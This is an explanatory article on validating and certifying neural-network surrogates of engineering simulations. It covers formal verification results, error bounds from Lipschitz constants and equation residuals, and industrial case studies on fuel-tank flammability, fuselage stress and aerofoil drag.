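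A solver has no finite list of right answers to check a network against, but a known physical property can sometimes take the list's place. Ducoffe's main example is a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance on board, where the reference model is too heavy to run. Underestimating the distance is dangerous, so the network's estimate must never fall below the reference value. Braking distance rises with speed, so if the reference gives 900 m at 60 m/s, its value at any speed between 58 and 60 m/s is at most 900 m. A verifier that proves the network predicts at least 900 m over that whole interval therefore proves that it never underestimates the reference there, with only one run of the reference model.

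The guarantee leads to overestimation, here by up to 59 m at the lower end. In the talk's industrial data, a network trained without any guarantee had a root mean square error of 3.3, compared with 445.7 for one trained to meet the guarantee. A finer grid would reduce the overestimation but require more reference runs. Drag follows no such rule, since raising a boot lid can increase or reduce it.

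### What the tools can do in 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time, each within 116 seconds. They proved 139 and refuted 47. One of the three, Vibecheck, was new. Its makers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, and it came second overall.

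The ACAS Xu networks are small, though, with about 13,000 parameters each. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 questions within 100 seconds each, but each question covers only small changes to a single picture. One set of image classifiers in the competition uses attention, as the 12.5-million-parameter car surrogate does, but its makers deliberately kept each network under 80,000 parameters. A useful proof about a car surrogate would also have to cover a wide range of shapes.

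Verifiers are programs and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and another tool made 955. Under EASA's position on tools, a manufacturer relying on a verifier would presumably have to qualify it or check its answers independently. Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample, but a claim that a property holds is much harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

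Another gap is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer on the aircraft rounds every result. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one required, if they know how large the rounding errors can get.

### A stress surrogate and its stability

*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), by the European aviation regulator EASA and Collins Aerospace, applied these methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components. According to Cofer (2023), who presented the project for Collins, one of its goals is to establish formal methods as an expected way to meet certification objectives. Collins also supplied three such networks to the competition, with 400 to 800 inputs each. Entrants must check whether the estimate stays steady when sensor readings are disturbed, moves in the right direction as the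 readings change, and stays in an expected range. According to EASA's summary of the project, the methods still need research on scale and on models with many inputs.

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work to a design surrogate. Its Airbus network predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. The network has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units, or about 77,000 parameters. The property is local stability, which requires that when every load changes by up to 5%, each predicted stress changes by at most 5%, or by at most 1 unit where the stress is 10 units or less.

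The test covered 1,000 load cases in three stages. A quick search found counterexamples in 442 cases, bound calculations proved 554 of the rest, and an exact method proved the last four. The three stages took 17 seconds in total, compared with 267 for the exact method alone. A version of the network trained for 250 times as long did no better, with counterexamples in 448 cases. Failing on 44% of cases looks alarming, although these were early research prototypes.

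Failing the 5% rule may be less alarming than it looks, because a perfect surrogate could fail it too. Suppose two loads contribute +60 and −40 to a stress of 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the contributions become 63 and −38, and the stress in the real structure rises by 25%, to 25. Whenever loads partly cancel, the rule requires more stability than the physics has. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest looking at looser limits.

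The opposite problem, that an inaccurate network can pass the test, is more serious. A network that predicted the same stress for every load case would pass perfectly, because the test measures only stability. An engineer also needs to know how far the network's predictions are from the solver's. The proofs also cover only inputs near the 1,000 chosen cases, as the paper states in a footnote.

### Filling the gaps between solver runs

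A proof can take the solver into account by comparing it with the network at a grid of points and limiting how much each can change between them. This requires a Lipschitz constant for each, the largest rate at which its output can change as the input changes. *Safe Design of Stable Neural Networks for Fault Detection in Small UAVs* describes this constant as a formal measure of a network's stability. An upper limit on the network's constant can be calculated from its weights, but the solver's has to come from knowledge of the physics.

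Let $L_S$ and $L_f$ be the constants for the solver and the network. If $x$ is at a distance $r$ from a checked point $x_i$ where the two differ by $e_i$, then

$$|S(x) - f(x)| \le |S(x) - S(x_i)| + |S(x_i) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - f(x)| \le e_i + (L_S + L_f)\,r$$

Below stall, the lift coefficient of a thin aerofoil rises by about 0.11 per degree. Suppose the engineer can justify Lipschitz constants of $L_S = 0.12$ per degree for the solver and $L_f = 0.13$ per degree for the network, runs the solver every 2°, and finds errors of at most 0.005 at those points. Halfway between two runs, the error bound is $0.005 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.255$, which is more than the lift coefficient changes over two degrees. The bound is this loose because it must allow for the solver's prediction rising while the network's falls. Reducing it to 0.02 takes a run every 0.12°, or about 84 runs for a range of 10°, which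 is feasible for one input.

A grid soon becomes impossible to run as inputs are added. Ten points per axis means 100 runs for two inputs, 100,000 for five and 100 million for the airliner's eight flap and slat settings. For the 26 inputs of the aircraft stress model in *Towards certification* (2024), it means $10^{26}$. At a millionth of a second per run, the grid would take over 200 times the age of the universe. Even then, a design in the corner of a cell would be a quarter of an input's full range away from the nearest run ($0.05 \times \sqrt{26} \approx 0.25$). Statistical guarantees avoid this problem because the number of random tests they need does not depend on the number of inputs, but they allow a share of failures.

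A verifier can use the network's weights to analyze a whole box of designs at once, so the network doesn't need to be evaluated on a grid. The solver still does, because it returns only one result per design.

Buckling breaks the argument even for one input. A perfectly straight column stays straight up to its critical load $P_c$. Just above it, the sideways deflection $d$ of a column of length $\ell$ is approximately

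$$\frac{d}{\ell} \approx 0.9\sqrt{\frac{P}{P_c} - 1}$$

At 1% above the critical load the column has moved by 9% of its length, and at 0.01% above it by 0.9%. The curve steepens without limit as the load approaches the critical load, so no $L_S$ exists. A real column is never perfectly straight, so its curve has a finite but still very steep slope, which depends on imperfections that the engineer usually hasn't measured.

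Bounds may still be possible for some quantities of interest. The critical load, for example, changes smoothly with the column's dimensions. If a panel can fail in several ways, its reserve factor is the lowest of the values for each failure mode. It can have a kink where one mode takes over from another, but it won't jump as long as each value changes smoothly. A bound on a reserve factor is therefore conceivable, but a bound on peak intrusion after the metal has folded is not.

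### Checking a prediction against the equations

For some problems an engineer can bound the error of a single prediction without running the solver at all. The idea is to put the predicted field into the governing equation and see how badly it fits. The mismatch is the residual, and for well-behaved equations

$$\text{error} \le \text{constant} \times \text{residual}$$

Suppose a rod of length 1 is heated evenly, with both ends kept at zero. In suitable units its temperature $u$ satisfies $-u''(x) = 8$. If a network predicts $v(x) = 3.96\,x(1-x)$, which peaks at 0.99 in the middle, then $-v'' = 7.92$, so the residual is $8 - 7.92 = 0.08$ everywhere.

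The error $e = u - v$ satisfies the same kind of equation, $-e'' = 0.08$, and is zero at both ends. In general, if the residual is nowhere larger than $\rho$, the worst case is a residual of $\rho$ all along the rod, which gives $e = \rho\,x(1-x)/2$. This is largest in the middle, so

$$\max|e| \le \tfrac{1}{8}\max|r|$$

Here the bound is 0.01, so the true peak must be between 0.98 and 1.00. The exact solution, $4x(1-x)$, peaks at 1.00. The factor of 1/8 depends only on the equation and the length of the rod, so it holds for any smooth prediction that is correct at the ends, whatever network produced it. The bound limits the distance to the exact solution of the equation, so there is no mesh error to add. Tests are still needed to check whether the equation describes the real rod.

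The bound can be much larger than the true error. If the network predicts the exact solution plus a tiny ripple, $0.001\sin(10\pi x)$, the true error is 0.001. Differentiating twice multiplies the ripple by $100\pi^2$, so the residual reaches 0.99 and the bound is 0.12. Integrating the residual along the rod first gives a tighter bound, because its peaks and troughs largely cancel. The error is at most half the integral's largest deviation from its average, which gives a bound of 0.016 here.

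ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivative is zero except at the kinks, which makes the simple residual useless. An engineer would need a smooth network or the integrated form of the residual, but the exact verifiers work best on ReLU networks.

Still, the two approaches can be combined, because a residual depends only on the network and a known equation. One set of problems in the 2026 competition does something close to this for power grids. Its networks predict the best operating point of a grid from the electrical loads, and an added component calculates how far the prediction violates constraints such as the balance of power at each junction. The verifier has to prove that the violation stays within a tolerance when each load varies within a set range. This bounds the residual for all those loads without running a solver, but without the constant it does not show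 how far the prediction is from the true best operating point.

### Which equations have a usable constant

Engineers can calculate the constant for linear equations in which a small disturbance has a small effect. Steady heat conduction, small elastic deformations, electrostatics and very slow, viscous flow all qualify. The constant is large when the system offers little resistance to some disturbance, and a column under compression shows how this goes wrong. With its length and stiffness set to 1, its sideways deflection satisfies $-u'' - Pu = g$, where $P$ is the compressive load and $g$ comes from the sideways load. The critical load is $\pi^2$, and for root mean square values the constant is

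$$\frac{1}{\pi^2 - P}$$

The constant is 0.1 for an unloaded column, 1 at 90% of the critical load and 10 at 99%. No such constant exists at the critical load. So this method also fails at buckling, but with it the engineer can at least see the guarantee weaken as the load rises.

Turbulent flow has no usable constant for bounding a network's error by its residual. The Navier–Stokes equations are nonlinear, so how much a disturbance grows depends on the flow itself, and in turbulence small differences grow exponentially. If they grow by a factor of $e$ each time an eddy turns over, they are $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times larger after 20 turnovers. A residual of one part in a million then no longer gives a useful bound on the error. Average drag is much steadier than the individual eddies, but there is no general way to calculate a constant that relates the error in drag to the residual.

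The averaged equations that most industrial solvers use can have several steady solutions, as in Zafar and colleagues' airliner runs, so a prediction with a small residual may not be close to the correct solution. For many car surrogates, the residual can't be computed at all, because they predict only pressure and friction on the car's surface, and checking the flow equations requires the velocities in the air around it.

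In a fuel tank, for example, an engineer could bound a network's error for heat conducted through the walls, but not for the churning of the warm fuel and vapour inside.

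## What happened when industry tried to validate surrogates?

Boeing and Ghent University tested their fuel tank surrogate by training networks on simulated flights and counting the mistakes on flights kept out of training. They did not try to prove a bound on the error. Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid took a similar statistical approach to a surrogate for structural strength. A team from Sandia National Laboratories tested a small network with the checks engineers apply to flow solvers. The surrogates did well on most of these tests, but none of the three studies reports that an authority accepted one as evidence.

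### The fuel tank surrogate

An inerting system feeds nitrogen-enriched air into an aircraft's fuel tanks so that the vapour above the fuel has too little oxygen to burn. The oxygen level rises again during the climb, when the fuel releases dissolved oxygen, and during the descent, when outside air enters the tank. Heidari and colleagues used 12,000 simulated flights of an aircraft with such a system, 9,000 for training and 3,000 for testing.

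For each minute of a flight, the networks predict ten temperatures and nine oxygen levels in the tanks. A separate rule, which involves no learning, then classifies the minute as flammable if at least one temperature is in the range where the vapour can ignite and at least one oxygen level is above the limit for an inert tank. This division makes the surrogate easier to review because anyone can read the rule, and engineers can compare the predicted temperatures and oxygen levels with measurements from a real tank.

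*Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling for the Flammability Reduction System* (Heidari, Werthen Brabants and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier network by the same group. It predicted 109 outputs, most of which the flammability calculation doesn't need. It also learned partly from copied data, because the team padded short flights to the length of the longest one by repeating the last values. The new networks predict only the 19 outputs that matter and ignore the padding.

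The team scored all the versions on precision, the share of flagged minutes that really are flammable according to the solver, and recall, the share of the solver's flammable minutes that the surrogate flags. An ensemble of the new networks has a precision of 0.975 and a recall of 0.986. For every 1,000 minutes that are flammable according to the solver, the scores work out as follows (rounded):

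| Version | Found | Missed | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier network | 937 | 63 | 60 | 997 |
| New network | 984 | 16 | 42 | 1,027 |
| Ensemble of new networks | 986 | 14 | 25 | 1,011 |

The last column is recall divided by precision, times 1,000. For the ensemble, $0.9856/0.9753 \approx 1.011$.

The authority compares only the total exposure with the limit, so misses and false alarms cancel out. The ensemble misses 1.4% of the flammable minutes but overestimates the total by about 1%, which is the safe direction. The earlier network's total is closer, at 0.3% below the solver's, but only because 60 false alarms offset most of its 63 misses. There is no reason to expect the two to balance as well on other flights.

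The ensemble also classifies 99.973% of all minutes correctly, but this figure is high partly because flammable minutes are rare. The ensemble makes 39 mistakes for every 1,000 flammable minutes, so flammable minutes must be about $0.00027/0.039 \approx 0.7\%$ of the total. A surrogate that never predicted a flammable minute would therefore be 99.3% accurate.

An excess of 1% on an exposure of 0.7% is about 0.007 percentage points, far less than the 0.09 points that the rule allows for sampling error at 10,000 flights. If the true exposure is near 0.7%, the surrogate could be wrong by a factor of four without changing the result, because the pass mark is 2.91%. However, Boeing might submit a different figure, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 25* also counts the time when the inerting system is out of order. It limits that part of the exposure to 1.8%, and sets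 the same limit for the time when the system is working but the tank is still flammable. Heidari and colleagues do not report the two parts separately.

The averages also don't show how the missed minutes are spread over the flights. If the 3,000 test flights last five hours on average, they total 900,000 minutes, of which about 6,200 are flammable and about 90 are missed. The surrogate could have missed one minute at the start of each of 90 flammable spells, which would be harmless, or an hour and a half of a single flight that it got entirely wrong. In the second case, a larger analysis could contain many more such flights.

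### Uncertainty and unfamiliar flights

The team compared an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes, and quantile regression with separate networks for the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. The ensemble gave the most reliable estimates but was sometimes overconfident. Quantile regression needed less computing but gave wider bands, and dropout's coverage was inconsistent. On cars, the ensemble also did better than dropout in NVIDIA's raw results, while Chavare found the opposite on the bumper beam.

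The ensemble's average error stopped improving much after a few networks, but its coverage took about 23 networks to level off. Part of the reason is that a standard deviation estimated from very few networks is often too small. If the solver's result behaved like the prediction of one more network, a nominal 95% band would contain it 77% of the time with three networks, 85% with five and 93% with 23. Adding networks would not fix errors that all of them share.

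To test whether the ensemble could recognise unfamiliar cases, the team trained it without the maintenance flights, which start with unusual oxygen levels. The median standard deviation over each flight was clearly higher for these flights than for the others. This result is useful, but simply checking the starting oxygen level would also have worked, because it is a network input known in advance.

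Using 23 networks also reduces the time saved. If one network is 10,000 times faster than the simulation, 23 of them run one after another are about 400 times faster. The surrogate saves no time on a single analysis of 10,000 flights, the rule's minimum, because the 12,000 simulated flights already exceed that number. It does save time on much larger analyses. A million flights would take about as long as 2,300 simulations, plus the original 12,000. The larger sample would also raise the pass mark from 2.91% to 3%, but this helps only if the surrogate's own bias is well below 0.09 percentage points.

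### Buying caution with the thresholds

Because the last step is an explicit rule, an engineer can make the surrogate more cautious without retraining it. Heidari and colleagues suggest widening the range of temperatures that count as flammable and lowering the oxygen limit. Under the rule that CustomsMobile reproduces, a tank is inert at low altitude if its oxygen level is 12% or less. Take six minutes in which the temperature is always in the flammable range:

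| Minute | Solver's oxygen | Surrogate's oxygen | Flammable, solver | Flagged, limit 12% | Flagged, limit 11.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 11.4% | No | No | No |
| 2 | 11.8% | 11.9% | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | 12.1% | 11.9% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | 12.3% | 12.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 12.6% | 12.7% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 11.9% | 11.7% | No | No | No |

With the true limit, the surrogate flags two of the three flammable minutes and underestimates the exposure by a third. With the lower limit, it flags all three plus one minute that isn't flammable, and overestimates the exposure by a third. Such an overestimate would not push a tank with an exposure of 0.7% over the allowed exposure, but it would make a tank at 2.8% appear to exceed it, and the manufacturer might have to install a larger inerting system.

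The paper gives no results for shifted limits and no method for choosing the shift. An engineer could choose the shift on held-out flights, increasing it until the surrogate's total exceeds the solver's in, say, 95% of random resamples of those flights. The engineer would then have to check the choice on a different set of flights.

American guidance already accepts crude models that err in the safe direction. The FAA's *Fuel Tank Flammability Reduction Means*, a draft advisory circular, lets applicants use the simple thermal model built into the FAA's own program if flight tests show that its predictions are conservative. For a tank with an inerting system, applicants may skip the thermal model and assume that the fuel is always at a flammable temperature, in which case a surrogate would only need to predict oxygen levels.

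The same draft would make it harder to add a network to the FAA's program. Applicants may modify the program only to represent the inerting system, the tank's thermal behaviour and fuel handling, and they must validate every change by detailed analysis and flight test. Testing a surrogate on held-out simulations would therefore probably not be enough. Heidari and colleagues report no comparison with flight data. The FAA says, however, that it will consider other means of compliance.

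Heidari and colleagues call the work an initial step. They say the next tasks are to improve the surrogate's explanations and calibrate its uncertainty estimates before anyone could use it for certification.

### Ten steps for a stress surrogate

Airbus has an internal working group on validating surrogates for loads and stress. Its joint work with the Technical University of Madrid produced the ten-step pipeline in *Towards certification*. The motive, according to the abstract of the journal version, was the lack of a clear definition of a certifiable validation protocol for an industrial surrogate.

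The pipeline's example is a network for fuselage panels. Its 26 inputs describe the loads on a panel, the panel's location and the manoeuvre. It outputs six reserve factors, one for each way the panel can fail, such as column buckling or shear failure, on a scale from 0 (extreme risk) to 5 (very low risk).

| Step | What the engineer does | Result for the stress network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | Choose the inputs, code them as numbers and cover the range of use | 26 inputs |
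| 2. Split | Check that the test cases are neither copies of training cases nor isolated from them | Over 95% of test cases valid |
| 3. Training | Pick a network that neither underfits nor overfits | No figure given |
| 4. Average error | Compare predictions with the reference values | $R^2$ of 0.999 for one failure mode |
| 5. Error distribution | Look at the whole spread of errors | Far more large errors than a bell curve predicts |
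| 6. Errors by input | Look for locations or loads with larger errors | Four stiffeners much worse than the rest |
| 7. Errors by output | Look for reserve factors with larger errors | Larger errors at high reserve factors |
| 8. Explanation | Rank the inputs by importance | Three inputs dominate |
| 9. Improvement | Add data, change the training objective, define the domain of use | Options only |
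| 10. Uncertainty | Build prediction intervals and check their coverage | About 95% |

Even encoding the inputs takes care. Stringers, the stiffeners that run along the fuselage, are numbered around its circumference. If there were 60, stringers 60 and 1 would be neighbours, but their plain numbers would be far apart in the network's input. The pipeline therefore gives the network the sine and cosine of each stringer's angle.

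To check the split between training and test cases, the team sorts the cases into about 800 groups by location and other non-numerical inputs, then measures the distance from each test case to the nearest training case in its group. A test case is valid if this distance is within the middle 95% of the same distances among the training cases themselves. The split is acceptable if at least 95% of the test cases are valid.

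This check catches test cases that are almost copies of training cases, which would make the network look better than it is. But if both sets come from the same source, about 95% of test cases should be valid by construction, so a sound split could narrowly fail. A valid test case is also only as close to the training data as those data are to one another, and with 26 inputs, even millions of cases are thinly spread.

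### What an R² of 0.999 left out

An $R^2$ of 0.999 means that the typical error is about $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3\%$ of the spread in the true values. Many surrogate papers would report only this. The pipeline also checks signed errors, because overestimating a reserve factor makes a panel look safer than it is, while underestimating it only makes the panel heavier.

In about 5% of the roughly one million test cases, or about 50,000, the network overestimated the reserve factor by more than 0.045. Some errors were much larger. The team tried to fit the errors with a bell curve and two other standard distributions, but statistical tests rejected all three. The bell curve predicted too few extreme errors, including some where the network dangerously underestimated the risk of failure. An engineer who took the standard deviation and assumed a bell curve would have missed these errors.

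The errors also varied across the fuselage, with a much wider spread at stringers 6, 19, 6p and 19p than at the others. The team recommends adding training data for these stringers or asking a stress engineer whether the physics there is unusual. Statistical tests confirmed the difference, but with a million cases they also detect differences too small to matter, so the size of the spread is more informative.

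A straight-line fit showed no trend in the errors across the range of one load, but when the team divided that range into bins, the average errors differed between bins. The network was therefore biased over parts of the range. Checking every combination of the 26 inputs in this way would take $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, separate analyses, so the pipeline relies on engineers and the importance ranking to choose which combinations to check.

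The team gets that ranking by shuffling one input at a time among the test cases and measuring how much the error grows. Three of the 22 inputs in the test mattered much more than the others, and a stress engineer should be able to explain why. As with other attributions, the ranking is harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, and fuselage loads tend to rise and fall together.

The network was most accurate for low reserve factors, which is useful because those panels are the ones at risk. The pipeline would reinforce this by training on relative error. An error of 0.05 would count eight times as much at a reserve factor of 0.5, where it is 10% of the value, as at a reserve factor of 4, where it is 1.25%.

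### Intervals and the domain of use

The last step builds prediction intervals from errors on held-out cases. The simplest method gives every interval the same width. Others let the width depend on the reserve factor or on one of the inputs. The intervals the team tested had about 95% coverage on a separate set of cases, with a margin of less than half a percentage point.

Each output has 28 possible intervals: one overall, one that depends on the reserve factor and one for each of the 26 inputs. The paper keeps only the range that all of them share and calls this the most conservative choice, which looks like a mistake because the shared range is the narrowest. If one interval is 0.45 to 0.55 and another is 0.40 to 0.52, the shared range is 0.45 to 0.52, and a true value of 0.42 or 0.54 falls outside it. The cautious choice would be the range that covers both, 0.40 to 0.55. If the 28 intervals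 missed independently, the shared range would contain the true value only $0.95^{28} \approx 24\%$ of the time. Real intervals overlap heavily, so the figure would be much higher, but it can't exceed the coverage of any single interval.

The paper suggests three ways to define the domain of use. The simplest is to check that each input is within its range in the training data. This is easy, but it can accept cases unlike any in the training set. If two loads always rise together in the data, for example, a case with one at its maximum and the other at its minimum still passes. A stricter test would require each new case to lie between training cases in all 26 dimensions at once, but this takes a lot of computing. The third option is a classifier that predicts where the network's errors will be large, much like the guard that Bombardier tested.

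The pipeline's main gap is that it sets no limit on the size of errors. It tests only whether the split is valid and whether the intervals have the required coverage. A network whose intervals were ±2 on a scale of 0 to 5 could pass both tests and still be useless. A manufacturer would have to add a requirement such as "never overestimate a reserve factor below 1.5 by more than 0.05", and the pipeline would then help find where the network violates it. The pipeline also treats the reference values as true, so it doesn't account for error in the stress calculation itself.

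Some of the same people applied the approach to metal fatigue. In *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures*, Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025) predict how many flights it takes for a detectable crack to form at each of 38 places in a tactical aircraft's wing. A single network for the whole calculation learned poorly, so they split the calculation into the stages engineers already use: flight conditions to stresses, stresses to damage, and damage to life.

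Splitting the prediction into stages lets a reviewer inspect the stresses, and it allows simpler models where those are good enough. On the ground, where stress depends mainly on fuel weight, a quadratic formula replaces the network. But errors can grow from one stage to the next. If fatigue life falls with the fifth power of stress, a stress that is 2% too low makes the predicted life about 10% too long.

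The reference lives come from a standard rule that adds up the damage from each load cycle as if the cycles did not affect one another, so even a perfect surrogate would reproduce that simplification. Despite the word "certifiable" in the title, Ladrón and colleagues offer the pipeline as a complement to the traditional method, to reduce the number of simulations.

### A laboratory study with wind tunnel data

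Unlike the two aircraft studies, the aerofoil study by Kirsch and colleagues, from Sandia and Texas A&M University, compares its surrogate with physical measurements. They simulated a standard aerofoil, the NACA 0012, at three Reynolds numbers and at angles of attack from −10° to 10°. They ran the cases on meshes of 240,000, 960,000 and 3.84 million cells to estimate the numerical error. They then trained a network with about 37,000 parameters on the resulting lift and drag, although they had only about 50 simulated cases.

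In cross-validation, the network's typical error in drag coefficient was about 0.0002, roughly 2% of a typical value of 0.01. Its error against the wind tunnel was below 20% over most of the range and closely followed the solver's own error. Most of the surrogate's error therefore came from the solver, so a better network would barely have helped. Comparing the network only with the solver would not have revealed this larger error.

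The network was about as accurate at a Reynolds number of 4 million, which the team had not simulated, as at the three values it was trained on. This is good evidence that it can interpolate within a smooth range. The team had left out angles of attack beyond 10°, where the air starts to separate from the aerofoil and some of the simulations did not converge.

The uncertainty estimates did less well, because the bands around the predictions missed much of the wind tunnel data. One likely reason is that the team left out uncertainty in the solver's inputs, such as the turbulence of the incoming air. The measurement error estimate was also rough, because the original test report gave only a remark on how well two repeated measurements agreed.

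Kirsch and colleagues suggest correcting the surrogate for its known bias. This would improve the match, but it is a form of calibration, so EASA's warning about models that hold only for the tests they were fitted to would apply.

The team also used a Sandia scheme for grading the maturity of simulations, which other researchers had adapted to machine learning. Kirsch, Fathi and Rider's slides, *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* (2024), replace the question of how faithfully a simulation represents the geometry with the question of whether the training data represent the cases of interest. The team also wrote a datasheet recording where the training data came from and what their limits are. A datasheet takes little effort to write and helps later engineers who did not build the network.

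In a follow-up with more varied flow conditions, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2025) compare accuracy near the edges of the training data with accuracy further inside. They write in the abstract that best practices for judging surrogates still need significant development.

### Has an authority accepted a surrogate as evidence?

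There is no documented case of an authority in aviation, road vehicles or nuclear power accepting a neural surrogate's output as certification evidence in place of a validated solver's. Manufacturers keep most certification files confidential, so unpublished cases may exist. Surrogates that only screen designs would not appear in the files.

The nearest documented case is a medical program, DEEPVESSEL FFR, which the FDA (2022) cleared on 1 April 2022 as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. It estimates fractional flow reserve from a CT scan. Fractional flow reserve measures how much a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow. According to Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA clearances, the program uses deep neural networks and belongs to a class of devices that simulate blood flow.

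Keya Medical, which makes the program, reports in a brochure a sensitivity of 86.9% per vessel against a target of 75%, and a specificity of 86.7% against a target of 70%. The lower confidence bounds, 80.6% and 82.0%, were also above the targets. The program misses about 13% of the vessels it should flag, while the fuel tank surrogate misses 1.4% of flammable minutes. The tasks are too different to compare these rates directly, but accuracy alone clearly did not decide the outcome. The medical program had numerical targets and results from real patients, and it supports a physician's assessment without replacing it. The fuel tank surrogate has only been tested against its own solver.

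The clearance is also an imperfect precedent because the program is the product, and its makers did not have to show that it reproduces a particular solver. An aircraft manufacturer could take the same approach only where it has enough real-world measurements.

Nuclear regulators have long worked with models fitted to data. For example, engineers largely use formulas fitted to experiments to predict critical heat flux, the rate of heating at which the water around a fuel rod no longer cools it properly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft report *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* sets out a general safety case for judging such models. Neural networks for the same task are at an earlier stage. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) presents the first results of an international comparison meant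 to lead to guidelines.

A regulator is also helping to write a more general method. Joshua Kaizer, who reviews reactor simulations at the Commission, chairs the ASME subcommittee on machine learning. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* (Kaizer, 2025) proposes a framework for networks that predict physical quantities. The framework lists a few statements that must be true of any credible model and requires evidence for each. Kaizer argues that frameworks built on past experience may overlook new kinds of error. His framework treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which engineers have knowledge beyond the data. Developers of solvers and surrogates would then have to answer the same questions, but surrogate developers would have less knowledge to draw on.
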